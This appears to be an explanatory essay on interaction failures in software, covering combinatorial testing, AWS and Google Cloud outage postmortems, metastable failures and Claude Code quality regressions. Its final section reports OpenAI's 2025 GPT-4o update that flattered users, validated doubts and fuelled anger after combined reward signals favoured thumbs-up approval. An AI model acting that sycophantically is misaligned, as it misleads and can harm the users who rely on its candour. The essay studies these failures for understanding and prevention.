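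Two systems can even affect each other with no technical connection. In one of the paper's examples, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, and each learns from clicks that the other has influenced. Ordinary software can form such loops too. Ford (2012), in *Icebergs in the Clouds*, imagines a case, "perhaps contrived", in which a customer's program moves traffic away from a busy server once a minute, while the cloud provider's program speeds up busy servers once a minute. Either program would settle down on its own, but together they overcorrect. The server becomes too idle, both programs reverse, and the swings grow.

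The Google principle comes from experience, and the paper gives no measurements for it. It is an exaggeration if taken literally, since many changes make no noticeable difference. It is more useful as a warning that the size of a change is a poor predictor of the size of its effect.

It also has to be adapted for a company that rents a language model, because the company usually doesn't retrain anything. The mixing happens in the text the model reads, which combines instructions, stored memory and tool results. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that one tool's output can influence all the reasoning that follows. A longer reply from the calendar could in principle change how an agent handles an email, though only experiments on combined changes can show how large such effects are.

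### The missing specification

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that the deeper difficulty is that learned models have no specification in the traditional sense. It compares two systems, each with three parts.

In a program that computes taxes, one part works out income, another works out deductions, and a third writes the return. Each part's output is right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income part. Fixing that fault can expose errors in other parts that it had hidden, but those errors already existed.

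The second system, which Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017, writes captions for photographs. A detector lists objects with a confidence score for each, a language model composes 500 sentences from those words, and a ranker selects the best one. For a picture of a teddy bear, the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. The researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, removing "computer" and giving full confidence to everything that was in the picture. The new caption was worse, because it described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear when there was no person. Kästner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra emphasis on "glasses" led the language model to add a person, since people wear glasses more often than teddy bears do.

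It is hard to say which part was at fault. The language model was meant to write plausible sentences, and it did. Nobody had promised that it would mention only objects on the list, and inventing a likely object often improves a caption.

Accuracy scores don't fill this gap. Suppose each of three parts is right 95% of the time. If the whole is right exactly when all three parts are, it will be right between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on whether the parts fail on different cases or the same ones. But that rule doesn't hold for the caption system. The ranker can discard a bad sentence, which makes the whole system better than calculated, and a perfect detector can make the system worse.

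Kästner and colleagues admit that the contrast with ordinary software is one of degree, since most software specifications are informal and many are unwritten. Their example is two WordPress blogging plugins, one that replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the second runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the forecast never appears. Yet each plugin meets any reasonable description of its job. When such a dispute arises in ordinary software, they argue, engineers can still write a specification and use it to decide what to repair. That may be impossible for a caption, because people disagree about what a good one is.

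That argument seems strongest for tasks such as captions and weaker for many business tasks. A company can require that each invoice be paid once, even if it can't specify every sentence an agent should produce. But it has to think of the rule first. Doshi and colleagues imagine an assistant that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The user would recognise the mistake at once, yet nothing in the three tools forbids it. Zave had described a similar failure in ordinary email. Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his address, then switches on an automatic holiday reply, which answers her from his real address.

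### Counting the combinations

A team can look for such conflicts by hand when a system has few parts. An agent with a model, instructions, stored memory, an approval screen and six tools has ten parts. These form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, which a team could discuss in a few days. There are also 10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 120 groups of three, and some failures occur only when three parts interact. For example, the invoice was paid twice because of how the database, the agent and the approval screen worked together.

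Each added on/off setting doubles the number of possible configurations, so twenty settings give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Testing them all at one per minute would take about two years.

### The reply from combinatorial testing

Testing is easier than these totals suggest if most faults depend on only a few settings. One medical ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, whatever the other settings were. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. They reasoned that if no fault needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n conditions is effectively as good as testing everything.

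The saving is enormous. Twenty on/off settings form 190 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 760 to cover. Eight tests are enough:

1. In the first test, switch every setting off.
2. For the other seven tests, assign each setting a different group of four tests in which it is on. There are 35 such groups, and only twenty are needed.

Any two settings are then both off in the first test. They are both on in at least one other test, because two groups of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping. Because the groups differ, each setting is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

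Covering larger combinations of variables takes more tests. *Our Research Program*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, where this work continued, reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six or fewer variables. NIST also offers a tool that generates tests for combinations of up to six variables, and it considers the number of tests practical for most applications.

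This is good evidence, mostly from faults that arose naturally in real products such as medical devices, a browser and a server. But it probably undercounts faults that need many conditions, because those are harder to trace, and a failure report can list the conditions behind a fault only if somebody traced them. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found signs of this: hard-to-reproduce bugs seem to involve more factors, and combinatorial tests find them reliably only if the indirect factors are present during testing. The position paper *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* also argues that researchers know too little about which interactions occur in real systems.

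### Where agents break its assumptions

Kuhn and colleagues limit their 2004 argument to variables with a small set of discrete values, and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. An agent that reads free text and chooses its own steps meets neither condition.

The possible contents of a supplier's email don't fit on a short list. Testers can sort emails into categories, such as language, length and whether the sender disputes a bill, and test every pair of categories. But they have to choose the categories first, which is Downer's objection to tests in general. Testing every combination doesn't help with a category nobody chose, such as invoices settled by combined transfer.

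The order of steps causes a separate problem. An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences if it can reuse tools, and ten calls in ten billion. A tester can't simply assign a sequence the way they would set a switch to "on", because the agent produces it, partly in response to what each tool returns.

Combinatorial testing also works best when the same test gives the same result every time, but a language model's output can vary between runs. If a combination of settings causes a failure in one run out of 100, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, so the eight tests become 2,400 runs. That may be feasible, but rarer failures require even more runs.

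Finally, somebody has to recognise a wrong result. NIST notes that software testing normally requires an expected output for each test, although combinatorial methods can find a significant number of faults without one. The expected output is hard to define for an agent's prose but often not for its actions, so the method keeps much of its value for testing those. A company could vary the model version, the memory setting, the approval step and the available tools, run each combination many times, and compare the amounts paid with the amounts owed, without judging the agent's reasoning. If the company drew its trial invoices from past records instead of inventing them, some would probably be ones it had settled by combined transfer, even if no tester had thought of that category.

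## What cloud outages show

Software theory explains how working parts can combine badly, but not how much harm this does in practice. Some of the best evidence comes from cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage. After their worst outages, they publish postmortems, which are written accounts of what happened, why, and what will change.

People use "the cause" of an outage to mean several different things. A latent fault is a defect that does no harm until a later condition triggers it, and the trigger is the event that creates that condition. The failure may then spread to other services, and something may prevent recovery even after engineers have found the fault. Each of these can be foreseeable when the others are not.

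### AWS, October 2025

An outage in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), the outage started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on.

Before using DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets the addresses of machines that can take the request. The set of machines changes constantly, so AWS automated the directory entries. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and enter the newest plan in the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

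The latent fault lay in the order of an Enactor's steps. It checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then worked through the directory entries without checking again, and when it had finished it deleted any plans much older than its own. On 19 October this went wrong as follows:

1. One Enactor made its check, then met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
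2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every entry.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was long out of date.
4. The other Enactor, now cleaning up, deleted that old plan, although it was the one in use.
5. DynamoDB's main entry lost all its addresses, and the inconsistent state that remained prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

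Engineers had to repair the entry by hand. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 am.

AWS calls the fault a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Whether it was also an interaction failure depends on what counts as a component. The DNS automation as a whole was faulty, because it failed at its only job. But each Enactor followed its design, and an engineer watching only one would have seen nothing wrong.

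DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but most of the outage came after that. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a manager program that holds a "lease" on every physical server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while it was down. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

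When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to set up leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and every timeout added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am, after trying several other measures, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were in place by 5:28 am.

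That success left EC2 with a large backlog of network settings to distribute, so for several hours new virtual machines started without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, use a separate health checker to remove any that fail. The checker brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, and some health checks failed even though the underlying equipment was sound. The load balancers removed healthy capacity, put it back when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. Engineers stopped the automatic failover at 9:36 am. This part of the outage fits the definition of an interaction failure well, because the load balancers treated machines that were not yet connected as broken.

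The website where customers report problems failed in a similar way. It moved to another region, as designed, and it could bypass the system that holds account data if that system didn't respond successfully. But the system returned invalid answers, which the designers hadn't planned for, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

AWS had certainly expected Enactors to collide, because it used database transactions to keep their simultaneous updates consistent. Programmers have also known for decades that a check can go out of date before the program acts on it. This kind of failure was familiar, but apparently nobody had worked out how a stale check and the clean-up step could interact. AWS calls the sequence "unlikely" but does not estimate how often it would happen. The only warning of this particular failure was an Enactor's delay moments before it.

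The collapse in EC2 looks more foreseeable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how trouble in DynamoDB had spread to other services in September 2015. Arithmetic could also have helped predict whether the manager could restore a whole fleet's leases in time. In a hypothetical case where 100,000 servers need leases and the manager completes 100 a second, the last server waits nearly 17 minutes, and recovery fails if attempts expire sooner. (AWS published no actual figures.) AWS promised to add tests of this recovery process to its existing tests at scale, which suggests that the earlier tests had not covered it adequately. There was also some warning during the outage, because leases were expiring for more than two and a half hours before the attempt to renew them all.

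### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 12 June 2025, requests to Google Cloud began failing around the world. Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected cloud products, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Meet and the service through which companies use its Gemini AI models. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, copied Google's full incident report onto its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to that copy, the outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota.

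On 29 May, engineers added new quota checks to Service Control. The new code would crash if a policy contained a blank field. Google released the code region by region so that any problem would show up before it reached everyone. But the faulty code ran only after a certain type of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the release reached every region without the fault showing up.

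Two weeks later, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered Service Control's database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had switched off the new checks everywhere with a "red button" they had built for that purpose. In some of the larger regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Programs usually avoid this through randomised exponential backoff. They wait roughly twice as long after each failed attempt and add a random amount, so that thousands of copies don't retry at the same moment. Service Control lacked this protection, and recovery in the central US region took up to two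 hours and 40 minutes.

The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, records a disruption of two hours and 56 minutes at the highest severity level in its *Incident Review* (2025).

Service Control crashed on data it should have rejected, which was a component failure. The failure spread worldwide because of a mismatch between two procedures that each made sense. Google rolled out code slowly to catch errors, but sent quota data out quickly to keep its regions consistent. Nobody seems to have planned for data that could activate the same untested code everywhere at once.

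Google's engineers evidently thought the new checks might misbehave, since they built the red button. They could also have seen part of this particular problem, because at any time after 29 May a record of which code had run would have shown that the new checks never had. Google goes further and states that a feature flag, which turns on new behaviour for a few projects at a time, starting with internal ones, would have exposed the fault before general release. That claim seems too confident, because the flag would have helped only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the feature was on for a few projects. If engineers had turned it on everywhere by 12 June without meeting such a policy, the outage would have been the same.

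### Counting interaction failures

To estimate how common interaction failures are, Tang and colleagues read 55 cloud incident reports, including 20 recent ones from Google, 20 recent ones from Microsoft's Azure and all 15 that AWS had published as summaries. They judged 11 of the incidents (20%) to be interaction failures. These lasted from ten minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them also disrupted other services that relied on the failed one. The sample is small, so even if it were a random draw from all published reports, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

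The reports seldom described the faulty exchange in enough detail to study, so the researchers turned to open-source software, whose developers discuss faults in public. They picked seven data-processing systems that companies often run together and found 1,428 serious, resolved issues that seemed to involve more than one of them. They sampled 360, and two people classified each. The sample contained 120 interaction failures and 26 dependency failures, and the rest were not really cross-system issues. Interaction failures were thus more than four times as common as dependency failures, which are the kind fault injection is designed to find.

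| Where the mismatch arose | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of data | 61 (51%) | The file store HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, and the analysis program Spark rejects any file with a negative size |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates computing resources to it, follow different settings for the size of an allocation |
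| Control, such as scheduling and allocation | 20 (17%) | Flink repeats a request that YARN is still processing |

Most of the data mismatches were mundane. In 42 of the 61, the mismatch was in names, addresses, or the structure and types of the data. Tables accounted for 35 of the mismatches, while the simplest kind of storage, which holds one value under each key, accounted for none. Configuration problems were often just as basic. In 18 of 30, one system silently ignored or overwrote a setting meant to control how it worked with another.

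In 46 of the 115 failures with a code fix, developers added a check or improved error handling but left the faulty exchange between systems unchanged. For example, Spark's developers lowered the minimum file size that Spark would accept from 0 to −1. Spark then worked, but any other program that reads files from HDFS could still make the same mistake. In 68 of the 115, developers put the fix in a connector, a module written to interact with one other system. Connectors make up less than 5% of the code, so they are an obvious place to concentrate tests.

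Few existing tests cover interactions between systems. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together, involved any of the other systems Spark depends on. Tang and colleagues built a tool to see what more cross-system tests would find. They used it on Spark and Hive, a system for storing tables, because that pair had the most failures in their collection. The tool generated 422 values, about half of them deliberately invalid, wrote them through one interface and read them back through another. It checked whether valid data came back unchanged, whether the systems rejected invalid data or corrected it with a warning, and whether every interface behaved the same way.

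This exposed 15 discrepancies in recent versions of the two systems. For example, a decimal number with too many digits produced an error through one interface and an empty value through another. An agent that later read the table could not tell whether the value was empty for this reason or because nobody had entered a number, which is much the same problem as the empty payment date. Developers acknowledged nine of the discrepancies but confirmed only two as bugs. For most of the others, they pointed to non-default settings that would avoid the problem, though Spark's SQL interface alone has more than 350 settings.

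The result is encouraging for predicting kinds of failure, because the researchers only had to state that data should survive a round trip, without guessing any particular fault. They don't show that any of the 15 would have caused a serious outage, and the method is harder to apply where nobody can describe a correct exchange so simply.

### A request every 500 milliseconds

A small timing mismatch between Flink and YARN could lead to a growing number of excess container requests. YARN allocates containers, which are shares of a cluster's memory and processors. Flink kept a count of the containers it still needed and requested that number from YARN every 500 milliseconds. The count went down only when YARN reported an allocation. If YARN took longer than 500 milliseconds, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again, and YARN treated the repeat as a new request.

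Suppose Flink needs one more container every half-second and YARN hasn't yet delivered any. Flink requests one container, then two, then three, so after three requests YARN has orders for 6 containers, twice what Flink needs. After *n* requests the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. By the 89th request, 44 seconds after the first, YARN has orders for 4,005 containers when Flink needs 89. In the case users reported, the total passed 4,000 and overloaded YARN.

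Flink's developers had assumed that an answer would always arrive within the 500-millisecond interval, but YARN did not guarantee this. The assumption probably held in tests with small jobs. In May 2019 the developers made the interval adjustable, which helped users who knew to adjust it. In November they made Flink withdraw its outstanding requests sooner, then changed how it starts containers so that it no longer had to wait for each one. Someone could have foreseen this kind of failure by asking what Flink would do if an answer took longer than the interval. The rate would have been harder to predict, since it depended on the size of each user's job and how busy the cluster was.

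### Metastable failures

Flink's repeated requests slowed YARN down, which led to more requests. A loop like this can keep a system overloaded after the original trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A server answers three requests per round, and its queue holds ten. If more than four requests are waiting, those in excess of four time out, up to three per round, and copies of them join the queue two rounds later. The originals stay in the queue, so the server ends up doing some work twice. Now suppose that a single burst of requests reaches an idle server and that nobody sends anything new afterwards. Their equations give these numbers of waiting requests:

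| Size of burst | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 requests | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 requests | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The queue empties after a burst of nine requests, but not after a burst of ten. With ten, the server clears three requests in every round and three copies replace them, indefinitely. The server looks fully busy although no user has asked for anything new. In this example, discarding just one of the seven waiting requests is enough to let the queue drain.

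*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that produced the same effect in a real database. A client sent about 6,200 requests a second and retried any request that went unanswered for three seconds, up to four times. The researchers then cut the main database server's processing power for ten seconds. The database recovered from a 78% cut, but it did not recover from an 80% cut during a 500-second run. After the 80% cut, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The database did recover when the 80% cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten, or when the normal load was about 30% lower. The paper presents a single run for each setting, so the exact threshold may vary, but the margin between recovery and failure is clearly narrow. Even an engineer who fully understands this kind of failure would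 struggle to predict whether a system will recover when a difference of one second can change the outcome.

It is easier to calculate a load at which the failure can't happen. Suppose a service can handle *C* requests a second and retries can multiply its work by at most *w*. It can then keep up with any load below *C*/*w*, even in the worst case. If the capacity is 300 requests a second and each request is retried at most twice, *w* is 3 and the safe limit is 100. Without a cap on retries, no load is safe. Retries in separate layers also multiply. If an agent's harness makes three attempts at each tool call, and the tool makes three attempts at each database query, one action can turn into nine queries, and the safe limit falls to 33.

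Few companies accept such a limit, because it leaves most of their machines idle in normal times. Huang and colleagues describe the usual choice, which is to run above it. A database that can process 300 requests a second can serve 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can process. A failure can also use up spare capacity elsewhere. When a Google Cloud zone in London lost power in October 2026, the work that moved out of it saturated the region's other zones.

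Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are. They found 21 such failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and engineers' mistakes or latent bugs triggered about 45% of them. About 45% of the failures had more than one trigger.

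Removing the trigger, as engineers naturally try to do, doesn't end a failure of this kind. Brooker (2021) endorses Bronson and colleagues' view that the loop is the real root cause, because many different triggers can set off the same loop. Fixing only one trigger leaves the system open to the next. Huang and colleagues also found repairs that may have made matters worse. After a 2014 outage of SimpleDB, an AWS database, engineers concluded that its servers had given up too early and should keep retrying. In the DynamoDB disruption about a year later, in 2015, storage servers retried persistently and overloaded the service they were trying to reach. After one outage at Spotify, engineers began recording more detail about failed requests. In the next outage, the extra recording increased the work needed to handle each failure and added to the load.

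The EC2 collapse of October 2025 follows this pattern closely: expired leases triggered it, and timeouts formed the loop. AWS already had at least ten years of experience with such loops, even if none had occurred before in that manager program.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues want to meet a challenge from Bronson's paper, in which an executive asks for a prediction of the next metastable failure instead of an explanation of the last. They prove that, in their model, metastability requires feedback. Without it, the output depends only on the last few rounds of input, so a system that has been through a burst soon behaves like one that hasn't. Feedback alone isn't enough, since an ordinary queue has it and still recovers. They therefore propose that an engineer simulate two copies of the system, one starting idle and one starting in a suspect state, give both the same input, and look for a cycle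 in which their outputs keep differing. This could reveal a failure before release, but only if the model includes the relevant feedback loop.

Testing the real system can also expose these failures. Twitter ran regular peak-load tests, and one of them pushed a mature service into a metastable state that only a restart could end, without causing a public outage. Such tests seem to be less common than they should be. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (2024) reports that retry code is commonly under-tested, although it is often a program's last defence against other faults. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written partly by employees of a large cloud provider, describes metastable failures as rare and says that existing protections prevent or contain the vast majority of faults. This is an insider's judgement without published figures, but it is consistent with the field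 study by Huang and colleagues, which found few cases, all of them severe.

### Planting bugs to see how far they spread

Incident reports cover only faults that caused incidents. In *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) created their own faults, so they could also count the ones that had no effect. They worked with OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. From 113 critical bugs that its developers had fixed, they took the five most frequent types, such as a missing function call or a wrong return value. In each of 911 tests, they planted one bug of these types in the parts of OpenStack that manage virtual machines, storage and networks. Each test set up a typical collection of virtual machines, disks and networks with the bug switched on, then repeated the work with it switched off.

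Of the 911 tests, each with one planted bug, 431 showed no visible problem and 480 ended in failure. In 37.5% of the failures, the problem spread across several components. This happened in 180 tests, or about one in five. When the problem spread, a component other than the faulty one reported the error 68.3% of the time, so an engineer who started with the error message would usually have started in the wrong place. In 7.5% of failures, the damage remained after the researchers disabled the bug and began again with new resources, so they had to restart OpenStack and restore its database from a backup. In 8.5% of failures, the logs contained no serious error message.

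Cotroneo and colleagues deliberately caused component failures, so their experiment measures how failures spread, not how often correctly working components interact badly. They also ran all of OpenStack on one virtual machine, partly to keep sporadic network faults from disturbing the tests, so the results may not hold for a cloud spread over many machines. The numbers are still valuable because the researchers know how many bugs they planted and can state a rate.

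### What postmortems leave out

Companies choose which incidents to write about. AWS lists seven summaries from August 2019 to October 2025, but it must have had many smaller incidents. Tang and colleagues' 20% is therefore a share of the outages that providers thought serious enough to explain, and interaction failures may be more or less common among the rest. A race like the one between the Enactors may also have ended harmlessly many times before October 2025 without anyone outside AWS knowing.

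The published accounts also leave out important details. Only four of the 11 reports that Tang and colleagues classed as interaction failures mentioned a code fix to the interaction itself. Huang and colleagues had to judge for themselves what kept some failures going, and marked several as only plausible examples. AWS doesn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow. Google doesn't explain how a policy with blank fields got into its database, and its two accounts are somewhat hard to reconcile. In the short one, published the next day, Google blames an "automated" quota update, but in the full report it says engineers responded by freezing "manual" policy changes.

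Hindsight is harder to correct for. Once readers know that a plan was deleted while in use, checking only once at the start looks like an obvious mistake, and they don't see the hundreds of other design decisions that looked equally risky or equally safe at the time. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, similarly says that outsiders can't understand why Google's code lacked backoff without knowing the code's history. The blog's writer also guesses that backoff is hard to test because the system almost never runs in the state that would call for it. A postmortem is therefore good evidence that a type of failure can occur and fairly good evidence of how it unfolded, but poor evidence that the engineers should have foreseen it, unless it also records what they knew beforehand.

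Finally, all these sources over-represent failures that people notice. In 89 of the 120 failures Tang and colleagues collected, something crashed or would not run, and they warn that developers are less likely to record silent failures. The double payment would not have appeared in any of these studies, because no service went down and there was no error message. The company might have found out only when the supplier sent the money back.

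## Postmortems from AI developers

The cloud studies mostly cover failures that stopped something from running. AI developers have published accounts of failures in which the service kept answering but its answers got worse. No alarm goes off when such a failure starts, and engineers may spend weeks deciding whether anything is wrong.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic that lets the company's Claude models read, edit and run a user's programs. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code's work had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes to the product. The models had not changed, and outside programs that called them directly were unaffected.

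On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The change worked as intended, and Anthropic knew before release that it would make results slightly worse, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

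The change of 26 March contained a bug. As an agent works, its harness normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also keeps a cache of the text it has recently processed for a session, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. Once a session has been idle for an hour the cached text is gone, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave an extreme example, reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, would spend a significant part of their usage allowance on one message. Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then return to sending all of it. What happened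 instead was this:

1. A user resumed a session after more than an hour. The harness asked Anthropic's servers to keep only the most recent block of reasoning, as intended.
2. On the next turn the harness made the same request again, and the servers discarded everything except the latest block.
3. This continued on every turn for the rest of the session. A message sent while the model was in the middle of using a tool started a new turn, so the model lost even its reasoning about the current step.
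4. Each deletion changed the conversation's text, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It was a component failure because the harness did not work as designed, but any single request looked normal. The servers processed a valid request, and the model worked with the text it received.

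The length limit came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. A line in Claude Code's instructions limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. This case is the closest of the three to an interaction failure, because the limit was a reasonable request and Anthropic attributes the harm to its combination with other changes to the instructions.

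### Why the checks missed the caching bug

The caching change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't describe the individual tests, but the bug was awkward to reproduce. A tester had to leave a session idle for over an hour, resume it, and continue for several turns. A test that stopped at the first request after the break would have passed, because the harness was supposed to drop old reasoning at that point. A longer test would have caught the bug only by inspecting the requests, or by recognising that the agent was still producing edits but no longer had the reasoning behind them.

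Anthropic calls this a corner case, but it was ordinary use for some customers. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, often leaves sessions for an hour or even a day, and had 11 of them waiting when he read the postmortem.

Anthropic's staff presumably leave sessions idle too, but many of them were using a version built for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, which ran only inside the company, involved how its servers queued messages and made the bug harder to reproduce. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. This was itself a feature interaction, because the display change prevented the caching change from doing damage in those sessions, which also removed the evidence of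 the bug. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

InfoQ's headline calls the three changes overlapping, but the dates show that only two of them were ever active together.

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning erased after a break | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | Yes | Yes | No |
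| 7 to 10 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | No | No | Yes |

A customer who updated promptly could have had two problems on 5 April, none on the 13th and a new one on the 18th. Someone who had raised the effort setting by hand would have avoided the lowered default but could still have lost the agent's reasoning after a long break. A customer who never took long breaks would have seen nothing wrong from 7 April, when the default went back up, until the length limit was introduced on the 16th. No single date or setting fitted all the reports, and Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual level of user complaints. Anthropic gives no figure for the share of sessions affected.

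Small declines are also hard to see in evaluations. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 500 test tasks. On a fresh set of 500 similar tasks, the same agent's score will typically move by about 2.5 points by chance, so a real drop of three points doesn't stand out. Testers need about 2,900 tasks for each version to detect that drop four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but it remains large for coding work, where an agent may take many minutes per task.

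One customer, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Counting the files read before each edit is useful because it requires no judgement about the quality of the result, but it cannot show which change caused the shift.

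Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. According to InfoQ, some users disagreed, pointing out that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that only detailed logs show this. The postmortem doesn't discuss these handoffs. One user also reported that the length instructions were still in place after Anthropic had announced their removal.

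### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

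OpenAI's developers train such a model partly by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and users' approval. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when developers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

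As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 1.5 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by half a point, but with both, the flattering answer leads by one point and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI tested the combined model. The evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, the small group that had the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a training signal. If people tend to approve of flattery, these ratings will reinforce it in training and then improve the model's results in the test.

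Some of the experts who try out each OpenAI model before launch said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and its written principles discouraged it, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. Managers had to weigh the experts' vague unease against good metrics, and they decided to launch.

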